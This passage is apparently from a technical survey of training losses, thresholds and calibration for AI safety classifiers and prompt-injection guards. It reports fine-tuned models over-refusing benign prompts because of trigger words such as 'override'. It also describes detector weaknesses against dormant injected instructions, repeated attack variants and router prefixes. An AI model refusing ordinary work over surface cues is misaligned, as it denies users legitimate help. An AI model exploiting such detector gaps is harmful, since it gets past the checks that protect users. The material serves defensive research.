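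Datta and Rajasekar report that Raudra was the most robust of their models overall, but the effect of focal loss is hard to isolate because Mahendra and Raudra also have deeper classification heads and a different way of combining the encoder's vectors. The search chose the settings with the best macro F1, which is the average of the classes' F1 scores, and did not account for the costs of errors.

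### Capping one kind of error

Many developers find it easier to set a limit than to name a cost ratio. A product team may be unable to say how many false alarms equal one miss, yet know that it will not block more than one benign prompt in a thousand. Neyman–Pearson classification turns this into an optimisation problem:

$$\text{minimise } P(\text{pass} \mid \text{harmful}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{flag} \mid \text{benign}) \le \alpha.$$

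If the classifier ranks texts by their true probability of harm, the solution is the lowest threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate within $\alpha$. The developer can estimate that threshold from benign text alone, without knowing how common attacks are.

A limit on the false-alarm rate still implies a cost ratio. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, the limit $\alpha$ is 0.1%, and raising it by 0.01 percentage points would catch another 0.5% of attacks. Per million prompts, that means about 100 more false alarms and half an attack more caught. A team that refuses this trade is treating a miss as less than 200 times as bad as a false alarm. Working out the implied ratio helps a team check whether its limit is sensible.

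The team also has to estimate the false-alarm rate from a finite sample. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%, it needs to test at least 2,995 benign texts if none cause a false alarm, and more if any do. Losses that compare pairs of texts can be used to train the classifier to perform well at false-alarm rates below such a limit.

In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) reverse the constraint, capping the share of missed attacks and letting through as much benign text as possible. Their guardrails are general-purpose language models instructed by a system prompt to block or allow each text. Many such models don't give the developer a score whose threshold could be adjusted, so Jawad and colleagues search for a better system prompt instead.

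Their two methods, CPS and CRISP, both keep the true miss rate within the cap with 90% confidence. CPS, the simpler one, generates 20 candidate prompts from training data and tests each on held-out labelled attacks. From the number of misses it computes an upper confidence limit on each prompt's true miss rate, using a stricter confidence level because it tests 20 candidates at once. It discards every prompt whose limit exceeds the cap and picks the remaining prompt with the fewest false alarms on benign text. CRISP uses the test results to write new prompts over 20 rounds, and restricts how much it can learn from the held-out attacks so that the guarantee stays valid.

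When GPT-4o-mini was used to detect prompt injections hidden in documents, the original system prompt missed 60% of attacks. With missed attacks capped at 20%, CRISP found a prompt that missed 11% and blocked 14% of benign text. PIGuard, a dedicated classifier, missed 15% and blocked the same share of benign text. With the cap at 10%, CRISP's prompt missed 2% of attacks but blocked 42% of benign text, while CPS found one that missed 6% and blocked 16%. CPS found no acceptable prompt in four of the twelve prompt-injection settings, whereas CRISP found one in all twelve. Every certified prompt stayed within its cap on the test data.

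These false-alarm rates are far too high for a public service. Tighter caps also require more labelled attacks. With 20 candidates and the same confidence, certifying a 10% cap takes at least 51 attacks with no misses, and a 1% cap takes at least 528.

The guarantee applies only if future attacks come from the same distribution as the test attacks. It does not cover a stronger attacker that Jawad and colleagues also tested, who can submit up to 100 variations of each attack and succeeds if one gets through. Against this attacker, CRISP's prompt with the 10% cap still missed at most 7% of attacks, while a prompt from an ordinary optimiser missed 80%. This is encouraging, but the same CRISP prompt blocked 42% of benign text.

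A limit on false alarms can also apply when a classifier filters a model's text during generation. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier that estimates, after each token, the probability that the finished reply will be safe. The method bars any token that would take this probability below a threshold $c$. The paper proves an upper bound on the share of safe replies that the filter changes. If every prompt has a 95% chance of a safe reply, the bound is 0.6% for $c = 0.1$ and 5.3% for $c = 0.5$. The proof requires the true probability, which a trained classifier only approximates, so the paper also provides a way to set $c$ using held-out safe replies.

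### Errors that fall on particular groups

An overall false-alarm rate can hide large differences between kinds of benign text. In the version of Civil Comments that Duchêne and colleagues used, 8% of all comments are toxic, compared with 28% of those that mention homosexuality. A classifier trained with likelihood loss will learn that comments containing the word "gay" are more likely to be toxic in this data. If nothing else in a comment indicates whether it is toxic, a classifier with an effective threshold of 9% will flag it for the mention alone. People who discuss their own identity then have more of their comments blocked.

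Researchers measure this with three versions of the AUC, which Kumar and Kumar (2021), in *Investigating Bias In Automatic Toxic Comment Detection*, define. For a given identity:

- Subgroup AUC uses only comments that mention the identity. A low value means that the classifier has trouble separating toxic from benign comments within this group.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares benign comments that mention the identity with toxic comments that don't. A low value means that benign mentions score too high, which leads to false alarms.
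- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares toxic comments that mention the identity with benign comments that don't. A low value means that toxic mentions score too low, which leads to misses.

Kumar and Kumar tested older recurrent and convolutional networks. One of their best had an overall AUC of 0.963, but that figure didn't show how much worse it did on comments that mention certain groups. Its subgroup AUC for comments that mention each group was 0.962 for Christians, 0.950 for women, 0.873 for Black people, and 0.863 for gay or lesbian people.

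The RoBERTa models of Duchêne and colleagues had the same weakness. Combined across identities, the BNSP AUC was about 0.96 for all four losses, while the BPSN AUC was 0.890 for plain cross-entropy, 0.898 for weighted cross-entropy, 0.901 for focal loss and 0.892 for weighted focal loss. False alarms on identity mentions were therefore the larger problem with every loss. Focal loss's small advantage mostly disappears when class weights are added, so it is only weak evidence that focal loss helps. Architecture mattered more, and one convolutional network scored only 0.788.

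Class weights are a blunt tool here because they treat all benign text alike. A developer can instead give each combination of group and label its own weight, so that a false alarm on a benign comment about Muslims, say, costs more than one on a comment about football. Worst-group training goes further and minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest average:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{N_g}\sum_{i \in g} \log\left(1+e^{-m_i}\right),$$

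where $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters and $N_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$.

Suppose benign comments that mention one identity make up 2% of the data and have an average loss of 0.60, while everything else has an average loss of 0.10. A change to the classifier would cut the loss on those comments to 0.30 and raise the loss on everything else to 0.11. This would be worse under ordinary training, which minimizes the overall average, because that average would rise from 0.110 to 0.114, but better under worst-group training, which minimizes the highest group average, because that would fall by half.

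Worst-group training is vulnerable to the same problem as class weights. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so even the highest group loss leaves almost nothing to correct. Wang and colleagues cite Sagawa and colleagues' finding that worst-group methods needed regularisation to have the desired effect with cross-entropy. A different problem arises if annotators often disagree about comments on some topic. That group's loss stays high however good the classifier is, so training keeps concentrating on a group it can't improve.

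Training on extra labels may also help. Kumar and Kumar trained their networks to predict the type of toxicity, such as a threat or an insult, alongside the main label. The average subgroup AUC rose from 0.866 to 0.877 for the convolutional network and from 0.883 to 0.884 for the recurrent network.

A developer could also apply a separate cap on false alarms to each group. Jawad and colleagues did not study this, and they acknowledge that their overall pass rate may hide unequal errors between groups of users. The main obstacle is getting enough data. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1% for each of the nine identities that Kumar and Kumar examined, a developer would need at least 2,995 benign texts per identity, or nearly 27,000 in all, with no false alarms.

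## Penalties on overconfident scores

Cost weights and thresholds mainly address errors, but likelihood loss also keeps raising the classifier's confidence on examples it already gets right. A benign prompt with a signed margin of 2, to which the classifier gives an 88% probability of being benign, still has a gradient of 0.119. Ten thousand such prompts contribute about as much total gradient as 1,200 confidently missed attacks. Several losses add a penalty that weakens or reverses this gradient once a score is extreme enough.

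Extra confidence lowers the training loss very little. Raising an example's margin from 2 to 8 reduces its loss by only 0.127. If gradient descent acted directly on that example's score, this rise would take about 355 times as long as the rise from 0 to 2. Training on a large set of easy benign text can still raise margins that high, because the examples share features and their small gradients add up.

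### How extra confidence leads to false alarms

Overconfident classifiers raise false alarms because of the features they learn to rely on as their confidence grows. High confidence alone does not cause false alarms, since scores can be too extreme and still rank inputs in the right order.

Suppose nearly all the benign training prompts come from a few websites and share a style that the attacks lack. A linear classifier adds 4 to the score for a phrase used to override instructions and subtracts 8 for the familiar style. It classifies every training example correctly. In use, a harmless question in an unfamiliar style scores 0 and an attack pasted into a page in the familiar style scores −4, so no threshold can catch the attack without also flagging the question. If the classifier subtracted only 2 for the style, the attack would score 2 and rank above the question. Likelihood loss still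 favours the larger weight, because it lowers the loss on each benign training prompt in that style from 0.127 to 0.0003.

Words that are common in attacks cause a similar problem. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that when a surface feature predicts the label much better than the text's intent does, a model can reach a low training loss by using that feature alone. They tested language models fine-tuned to reject injected instructions. Inserting one word common in attacks, such as "sudo" or "override", raised refusals of benign prompts by up to 50%, while a random technical term of similar length had no such effect. Refusals also depended on where a question appeared in the prompt. One fine-tuned Llama 3 model refused 6% of benign exam questions when they came first and 90% when they came second, compared with 0.5% and 4% for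 the original model.

Safety classifiers have the same weakness. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, a set of benign prompts that contain such trigger words, and showed that Meta's first Prompt Guard flagged a harmless sentence containing "ignore". In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the guard model Granite flagged 1.8% of NotInject prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.5%. Qwen3Guard's false alarms on prompts with three trigger words had an average confidence of 78%, so a somewhat higher threshold might remove many of them, though it would also miss more harmful prompts.

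### The energy of an input

One penalty on confidence uses a quantity called energy. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed it as a way to recognise inputs unlike the training data. For a classifier that gives class $j$ the logit $f_j(x)$, the energy of an input is

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}.$$

The largest logit dominates the sum, so the energy is roughly the negative of that logit. For example, if a classifier has one logit for "benign" and one for "malicious", a benign prompt with logits of 8 and 0 has an energy of about −8.0 and a cross-entropy of 0.0003. A benign prompt with logits of 1 and −1 has an energy of −1.13 and a cross-entropy of 0.127. Likelihood training raises the correct logit, so it tends to lower the energy of training examples.

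Energy also contains information that is missing from the probabilities. Adding 5 to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 5. Liu, Owens and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on photographs of objects and animals. Its confidence was 1.0 on a familiar image and 0.99 on an unfamiliar picture of a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

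They also train the classifier to widen this gap. Their loss adds two squared hinge terms to cross-entropy:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\left\{\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\left[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\left[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x))^2\right]\right\}.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}$ is an average over ordinary training data, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}$ is an average over separate, unfamiliar examples, and $\lambda$ was 0.1 in the experiments. The first hinge term penalises familiar examples with energy above $m_{\text{in}}$, and the second penalises unfamiliar ones with energy below $m_{\text{out}}$. With margins of −10 and −5, for instance, the familiar image above would add nothing, while the house number would add $2.11^2 = 4.45$ before multiplication by $\lambda$. A single hinge on the difference between the two energies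 also worked, but training was less stable because the energies kept drifting.

With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, a detector based on ordinary confidence wrongly accepted 51.0% of unfamiliar ones. Using the energy score instead, on the same network, cut this to 33.0%, and training with the energy loss cut it to 3.3%. An earlier method, which trains the network to assign equal probability to every class on unfamiliar examples, reached 8.5%. Accuracy on the original classification task hardly changed.

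Some support also comes from text. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) covers systems that must detect when a user's request fits none of their known categories. On one standard dataset, training with an energy margin beat training with an entropy objective by 6.03% when both used the same detection method.

### The loss in Llama Prompt Guard 2

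Llama Prompt Guard 2 is a pair of small encoders, with 86 million and 22 million parameters, that Meta released in 2025 to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections. The model card, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, describes the loss in words as cross-entropy plus a penalty for large negative energy on benign prompts. It cites the work on images as inspiration, but the image loss lowers the energy of familiar examples, whereas Meta's penalty stops the energy of familiar benign prompts from falling too far. The good results on images are therefore weak evidence for Meta's version.

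Meta gives no formula. One that fits the description adds the following term for each benign prompt:

$$\lambda\,\max(0,\; m_0 - E(x))^2,$$

where $m_0$ is the lowest energy that carries no penalty. The table uses $\lambda = 0.1$ and $m_0 = -3$ as illustrative settings.

| Logits (benign, malicious) | Probability of benign | Cross-entropy | Energy | Penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
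| (8, 0) | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | −8.0 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| (1, −1) | 0.881 | 0.127 | −1.13 | 0 | 0.127 |
| (0, −8) | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | −0.0003 | 0 | 0.0003 |

Cross-entropy alone favours the first row over the second, and the penalty reverses this. The third row's logits are 8 lower than the first row's, so the classifier is equally confident, but the penalty is zero. A network could exploit this loophole by changing two constants in its last layer, which would lower both logits for every prompt without changing any score.

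Gradient descent does not necessarily take this route at first. The penalty's gradient falls almost entirely on the larger logit, here the benign one, so it first lowers that logit and reduces confidence. Meanwhile, cross-entropy keeps lowering the malicious logit, which raises confidence again. In this form, the penalty slows the growth of confidence but does not cap it. The finished model is still very confident on easy text. Meta's developer documentation, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, includes a usage example in which "Hello, world!" gets a jailbreak score of 0.001, equivalent to a signed margin of about 6.9.

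Such a penalty moves benign training prompts closer to the threshold, so any reduction in false alarms has to come from the features that the classifier learns. In the earlier example, a penalty on very confident benign verdicts would remove most of the training benefit of subtracting 8 for a familiar style. Meta similarly says that the penalty discourages overfitting to the benign training data. It is less clear that the penalty helps with trigger words, which raise the score because they are common in attacks.

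### Meta's results

Meta compared the two versions on a private benchmark, built from datasets that it had not used for training.

| Model | AUC, English | Recall at 1% false alarms, English | AUC, multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 (86M) | 0.987 | 21.2% | 0.983 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.998 | 97.5% | 0.995 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.995 | 88.7% | 0.942 |

The larger model's AUC rose by only 0.011 while its recall more than quadrupled, but the two changes are consistent. On average, 1.3% of benign prompts scored higher than a given attack under version 1, and only 0.2% did under version 2. A threshold that flags 1% of benign prompts falls between those two figures. *LlamaFirewall*, Meta's paper on the wider security system that includes the classifier, gives version 2 an English AUC of 0.98, which may be a misprint.

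The model card says that the jump in recall "is due to the custom loss function". *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) also credits the loss, but describes several other changes between the versions. Meta expanded the training data with new synthetic attacks and examples from attempts to break earlier versions. It changed the tokeniser to resist attacks that split words or insert spaces. It also narrowed the definition of an attack. Version 1 tried to detect instructions that might divert a model from its task, which caused too many false alarms, whereas version 2 flags only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions.

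Any of these changes could have improved the ranking. Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate depends only on the order of the scores, so lower confidence alone cannot explain the gain. The 22-million-parameter model far outperformed the larger version 1 in English, which shows that the new recipe matters more than size, but that recipe includes new data and a new definition as well as the new loss. Attributing the gain to the loss would require a comparison with a model trained on the same data without the penalty, which Meta does not report.

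The improvement was smaller on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that tests AI agents against instructions planted in their tools' output. With thresholds set so that the agents lost 3% of their usefulness, version 1 prevented 67.6% of attacks, the larger version 2 prevented 81.2%, and the best of three competing classifiers prevented 22.2%. Version 1 was already well ahead of the competitors without the new loss. Chennabasappa and colleagues caution that AgentDojo mainly tests a narrow class of attack.

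### Independent tests of Prompt Guard 2

Tests on other kinds of attack have been much less favourable. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) studied instructions in a document that take effect only after a later event, such as the user saying "thanks". At a 1% false-alarm rate, none of the three existing classifiers tested, including Prompt Guard 2, caught more than 52.7% of these attacks.

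Undefended agents carried out 34.3% of the attacks, and encoders retrained on examples of dormant instructions reduced this to about 8%. Changing the training data can therefore help a great deal, though this result doesn't show that the loss is unimportant.

*WebAgentGuard* (2026) tested both versions on attacks against agents that browse the web. Version 1 caught 33.1% of the attacks and version 2 caught 2.1%, and about half of each version's flags were correct. These figures and the reported accuracies imply that version 1 also flagged about 33% of the benign examples and version 2 about 2%, so neither version did noticeably better than flagging examples at random. Many of these attacks may fall outside version 2's narrow definition.

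*SelfGrader* (2026) reports that a Prompt Guard model has an average false-alarm rate of 0.93% on benign prompts and 2.5% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. Even the lower rate would be too high for a busy service.

### Entropy penalties and label smoothing

Two older methods limit confidence on harmful and benign text alike. An entropy penalty rewards the classifier for spreading its probability across the labels. If $p$ is the probability of the correct label and $\beta$ sets the strength, the usual form for two classes is

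$$L = -\log p - \beta H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p).$$

The entropy $H$ is highest at $p = 0.5$ and falls to zero at certainty.

Label smoothing changes the target instead. With a setting of $\alpha = 0.05$, training treats a harmful text as 95% harmful and 5% benign. In terms of the signed margin, the loss becomes

$$L = -(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(m) - \alpha\log\sigma(-m) = \log\left(1+e^{-m}\right) + \alpha m,$$

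which is likelihood loss plus a fixed charge for each unit of margin. On average, it equals the likelihood loss on data in which a random 5% of the labels are wrong.

| Loss | At a margin of 2 | At a margin of 8 | Best margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood loss | 0.127 | 0.0003 | infinite |
| With an entropy penalty, $\beta = 0.3$ | 0.017 | −0.0006 | 3.44 |
| With label smoothing, $\alpha = 0.05$ | 0.227 | 0.400 | 2.94 |

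Label smoothing and the entropy penalty both give the margin a finite best value, but once the margin has passed that value, label smoothing can push the score back far harder, about 100 times as hard at a margin of 8. Entropy is almost flat near certainty, so an entropy penalty works best if it applies from the start of training.

A cost-based threshold can fail badly after either kind of training. With these settings, the ideal classifier gives a certainly benign text a 3% probability of harm under the entropy penalty and 5% under label smoothing, so a threshold of 0.01 would flag everything. As with focal loss, the developer has to convert the outputs back into true probabilities before applying the threshold.

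With unlimited data and capacity, neither the entropy penalty nor label smoothing changes how a classifier ranks texts. A text with a 70% chance of being harmful would get a probability of about 0.66 under the entropy penalty and 0.68 under label smoothing, but texts more likely to be harmful would still get higher values. The ranking can improve only if the penalty leads a real classifier to rely on better features, as with energy.

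Zaratiana and colleagues report F1 scores only for the complete GLiGuard system, so the scores don't show how much its entropy term contributed. Even with the term, the encoder remained sensitive to harmless trigger words, which they list as a problem for future work. On replies from XSTest, which includes safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, GLiGuard had an F1 of 74.3, compared with 94.7 for the much larger guard model WildGuard. Zaratiana and colleagues attribute some of GLiGuard's false alarms on XSTest to surface cues.

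### Correcting probabilities after training

A developer who only needs better probabilities can keep the same loss and use temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant $T$ chosen to minimise likelihood loss on held-out examples. With $T = 4$, a score of 8 becomes 2, and the probability of harm falls from 0.9997 to 0.88. For a two-class classifier, scaling doesn't change the order of the texts, the AUC, or the recall at any false-alarm rate. It doesn't change verdicts at the default threshold either, because that threshold is a score of zero, which stays at zero, so it removes no false alarms unless the developer also moves the threshold. With three or more labels, temperature scaling can change the order of texts ranked by the probability of one label.

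*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* measured how closely the confidence of older guard models matched their accuracy. The study grouped verdicts by confidence, calculated the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighting each group by its size. This weighted average is called the expected calibration error. The lowest average error across datasets was 14.4% for prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% for replies, from MD-Judge. The error varied widely between datasets. For the first Llama Guard, it was 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation set and 68.1% on the HarmBench prompts.

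WildGuard classified jailbreak prompts with an F1 of 92.8%, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated, with a calibration error of 34.9%. If both figures describe the same verdicts, overconfidence alone cannot explain this error. An F1 of 92.8% implies that at most about 13.4% of verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can contribute no more to the calibration error than the share of wrong verdicts. At least 21 points must therefore come from groups of verdicts that were right more often than WildGuard's confidence suggested. Lowering its confidence across the board would make the probabilities in those groups worse.

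The study found temperature scaling more useful for replies and contextual calibration more useful for prompts. Contextual calibration, which needs no labelled examples, measures a guard's bias by giving it an input with no content, then corrects its other verdicts for that bias. With two labels, it adds the same constant to every score if the guard's instructions stay the same. Unlike temperature scaling, it can therefore change verdicts at the default threshold, reducing misses but adding false alarms, or the reverse. Neither method changes the ranking of the scores.

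## Losses that compare pairs of examples

Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate depends only on how a classifier ranks texts, but most of the losses described so far evaluate each text separately. A developer can instead train on comparisons between the scores of two texts, between their embeddings (the vectors an encoder produces for them), or between two verdicts that a guard model wrote about the same text.

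### Ranking harmful text above benign text

The AUC is itself a count of comparisons. Suppose a test set has $P$ harmful and $N$ benign texts, and lower the threshold gradually from the highest score. Each time it passes a harmful text, the ROC curve rises by $1/P$, and each time it passes a benign text, the curve moves right by $1/N$. The strip of area under that step to the right has width $1/N$, and its height is the share of harmful texts that score above the benign text. Adding up the strips gives

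$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{PN}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j],$$

where $i$ runs over the harmful texts, $j$ runs over the benign ones, and the bracket equals 1 when the harmful text has the higher score and 0 otherwise. If three harmful texts score 3, 1 and 0 and two benign texts score 2 and −1, four of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.67.

Like the error count, this is a sum of step functions, so gradient descent can't use it directly. The usual remedy is to treat the gap $s_i - s_j$ as if it were a signed margin and apply a surrogate loss to it. With likelihood loss as the surrogate, the ranking loss is

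$$L_{\text{rank}} = \frac{1}{PN}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log\left(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\right).$$

A batch of 16 harmful and 48 benign texts supplies 768 pairs, although the classifier has to score only 64 texts.

The ranking loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair, so adding the same constant to every score leaves it unchanged. If an attack scores −2 and a benign prompt scores −8, the likelihood loss has a gradient of 0.88 on the attack, because a score below zero classifies it as benign. The ranking loss has a gradient of only 0.002 on the pair, because the attack already scores well above the benign prompt. The ranking loss therefore suits a developer who sets the threshold afterwards on benign text, but not one who needs probabilities.

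With unlimited data and capacity, the ranking loss would produce the same ranking as likelihood loss, because its expected value is lowest when the difference between any two texts' scores equals the difference between their log-odds of harm. The ranking loss can therefore help only when the classifier can't fit every text and has to accept some errors to avoid others.

The full AUC is also a poor target for a service that needs very few false alarms, because a classifier with a high AUC can still catch almost nothing at a strict false-alarm rate. Partial AUC keeps only the part of the ROC curve up to a false-alarm rate $\alpha$. Divided by $\alpha$, it is

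$$\text{pAUC}(\alpha) = \frac{1}{PK}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\;\sum_{j \in \text{top } K} \mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j], \qquad K = \alpha N,$$

where the inner sum covers only the $K$ benign texts with the highest scores. With 10,000 benign texts and $\alpha = 0.1\%$, it covers just ten of them. The result is the average recall over all false-alarm rates up to $\alpha$, so it is stricter than recall at $\alpha$ itself.

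A developer can smooth partial AUC in the same way as AUC, by applying likelihood loss to the gaps that involve the top $K$ benign texts. A small $K$ causes two problems. The first is that a random batch of 48 benign texts contains one of the top 0.1% less than 5% of the time, so taking the highest scorer in each batch in effect trains for a false-alarm rate nearer 2%. Keeping a running list of the highest-scoring benign texts in the whole training set would fix this. The second problem is wrong labels. If ten of the 10,000 benign texts are really harmful, a good classifier ranks them at the top, and every benign text in the loss is then mislabelled. Someone should read those texts before training on them, which is a small job.

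### One reply under two policies

A ranking loss can also compare two scores for the same text. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, train a model that reads a conversation and a written safety policy and judges whether the last reply complies. They intend its graded output mainly as a reward for training other language models, but the model is also a safety classifier. The score for harm should rise if the policy becomes stricter.

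Let $s_{\text{strict}}$ and $s_{\text{lenient}}$ be the log-odds of "unsafe" against "safe" for the same reply under the two policies, and let $\mu$ be a margin. The intended ranking loss is

$$L = -\log\sigma\left(s_{\text{strict}} - s_{\text{lenient}} - \mu\right).$$

With $\mu = 1$, the loss is 1.31 when the two scores are equal, 0.69 when the gap is 1, and 0.13 when it is 3. Jiang and colleagues print the formula with the log-odds of "safe" instead, presumably a misprint, since that would reward the model for being more permissive under the stricter policy. They add the ranking loss to the ordinary likelihood loss on the verdict.

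Most of the work goes into making reliable pairs of policies. A language model lists the kinds of violation within a category, such as "severed body parts" under violence, and orders them by severity. It then writes guidelines that ban the most severe kinds and allow the rest, with a different severity cutoff in each. Because the rewritten guidelines don't always have the intended effect, Jiang and colleagues test each pair with a safety classifier. They keep a pair only if they can be 95% confident that the classifier, under the stricter guideline, flags more than 95% of the conversations it flags under the lenient one. This requires at least 59 such conversations, even if the classifier flags all of them under the stricter guideline. In a manual check of 100 retained pairs, 85% were in the intended order.

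Jiang and colleagues report an F1 of 94.6% on CoSApien and 75.8% on DynaBench, two tests whose policies vary between examples. When they left out the graded policies, the model's probabilities matched observed frequencies less well. This also removed the pairs that the ranking loss needs, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the loss from that of the data.

### Pulling embeddings together

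Contrastive losses act on embeddings, before the classifier computes any score. They raise the similarity between texts that belong together and lower it between texts that don't. The supervised contrastive loss scales each text's embedding to a vector $z_i$ of length one, so that the product $z_i \cdot z_j$ is the cosine of the angle between two texts. For a text $i$ with a set of partners $P(i)$ in the same batch, the loss is

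$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a\neq i} e^{z_i\cdot z_a/\tau}},$$

where $a$ runs over the other texts in the batch and $\tau$ is a temperature. This is cross-entropy for the task of picking out the partner from the rest of the batch. Suppose the partner has a cosine of 0.8 with the text and two non-partners have cosines of 0.7 and 0.2. With $\tau = 0.07$ the loss is 0.22, and almost all of the push on the non-partners falls on the nearer one. With $\tau = 1$ the loss is 0.90 and the nearer one receives only 62% of the push.

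CoSENT compares similarities directly:

$$L_{\text{CoSENT}} = \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{u,\,v} e^{\lambda(c_v - c_u)}\Bigr).$$

Here $u$ runs over pairs of texts from the same class, $v$ runs over pairs from different classes, $c$ is the cosine similarity of a pair, and $\lambda$ sets the scale. The loss reduces to the ranking loss above, with similarities in place of scores, when there is one pair of each kind. With many pairs, the sum inside the logarithm concentrates the gradient on the comparisons that are most badly out of order.

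Neither formula produces a classification, so the developer has to add a classifier on top of the embeddings or compare each new text with known examples.

### Teaching a guard that two formats describe one case

*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of a contrastive term. The researchers observed that guards trained on prompts and replies often fail when the same harm appears in an AI agent's log. They therefore had a language model rewrite 1,000 cases from public safety datasets as conversations, agent logs and logs of several agents working together, which produced 8,482 training texts.

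In UniGuard, a text's partner is another version of the same case with the same label. Each batch holds two versions of each of 16 cases, so every text has one partner and 30 non-partners. The contrastive term pushes the text away from all 30, including harmful texts about other subjects. UniGuard relies on an ordinary cross-entropy term to separate harmful texts from benign ones, and gives it a weight of 1, against 0.3 for the contrastive term.

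A further term penalises the guard when its confidence on one version is more than 0.05 above the probability it gives the correct label on the other version. The penalty for underconfidence is half as large.

Pham and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3Guard, a guard model with 0.6 billion parameters, and tested it on three benchmarks whose formats or policies were not in the training data. ATBench consists of agent logs, while PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench supply a policy with each example. The table gives F1, and its last column gives the calibration error averaged over the three benchmarks.

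| Training | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 | 43.4 |
| Cross-entropy only | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 | 32.8 |
| With contrastive term | 66.0 | 66.8 | 74.8 | 30.0 |
| With confidence term | 42.6 | 37.6 | 64.4 | 8.4 |
| With both | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 | 7.9 |

Adding the contrastive term to cross-entropy raised the average F1 by 13.5 points. Pham and colleagues report a gain of 20.5 points, but their baseline includes the confidence term, which lowers F1 when used without the contrastive one. The new training data and classification head contributed more than either term, since cross-entropy alone scored 32 points above the original guard. The full model roughly matched the older general-purpose model GPT-5.2 on ATBench and DynaBench but scored 17 points lower on PolicyGuardBench. On ordinary prompts and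 replies, its F1 stayed within about one point of the original guard's.

The choice of contrastive formula seems to matter little. Pham and colleagues also tried a triplet loss, which is a hinge on the difference between two distances, and a penalty for assigning different verdict probabilities to two versions of a case. Average F1 was 69.1 with the triplet loss, 68.4 with the penalty and 68.7 with the supervised contrastive loss. All three use the fact that two texts describe the same case, which plain cross-entropy ignores, and this probably explains most of the gain.

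### Prototypes in place of a classifier

A contrastive loss can also use only the harmful and benign labels. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, fine-tuned a small sentence encoder with CoSENT on about 16,000 pairs. Two texts with the same label counted as a matching pair, and two with different labels as a mismatch. They then grouped each class's embeddings into 4 to 12 clusters and used the cluster centres as prototypes. A new text is classified as harmful if it is closer to a harmful prototype than to a benign one, after adjusting for a threshold.

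The four datasets were WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, which contain ordinary and adversarial prompts; question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails; and TomGibbs, a smaller set of multi-turn attacks written in word-substitution ciphers. Contrastive fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the prototype method by 9 to 18 points and that of a logistic regression on the same embeddings by 4 to 13 points.

Those gains are relative to the encoder before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with cross-entropy would also have improved the encoder, as it did BERT in the experiments of Hawkins and colleagues, so the result doesn't show that CoSENT is the better loss. On familiar data, the prototypes had a slightly lower AUC than logistic regression on the three larger datasets, for example 0.986 against 0.987 on WildGuardMix and 0.877 against 0.894 on BeaverTails. On TomGibbs, the prototypes had a slightly higher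 AUC (0.964 against 0.958) but lower accuracy (89.7% against 95.3%). The prototype method needed far fewer labels, because the regression used a separate training set of 36,000 examples for each of the three larger datasets. Its AUC was also at least 0.17 higher than Llama Guard 3's on every dataset, but Qiu and Li had adapted their encoder to each dataset and used Llama Guard as released.

When trained on one dataset and tested on another, the prototypes averaged 71.9% accuracy and the regression 70.3%. Most of this gap reflects a different balance of errors. The prototypes flagged 33% of benign texts and missed 26% of harmful ones, while the regression flagged 47% and missed 17%. Their average AUCs were almost the same, at 0.769 and 0.764.

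### Comparing a new prompt with known ones

*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison part of the classifier. It addresses services that send each query to one of several language models, where an attacker can add a short prefix that makes the router choose a more expensive or less safe model. The classifier checks for such prefixes, whether or not the query is harmful, so its results are only indirectly relevant to moderation.

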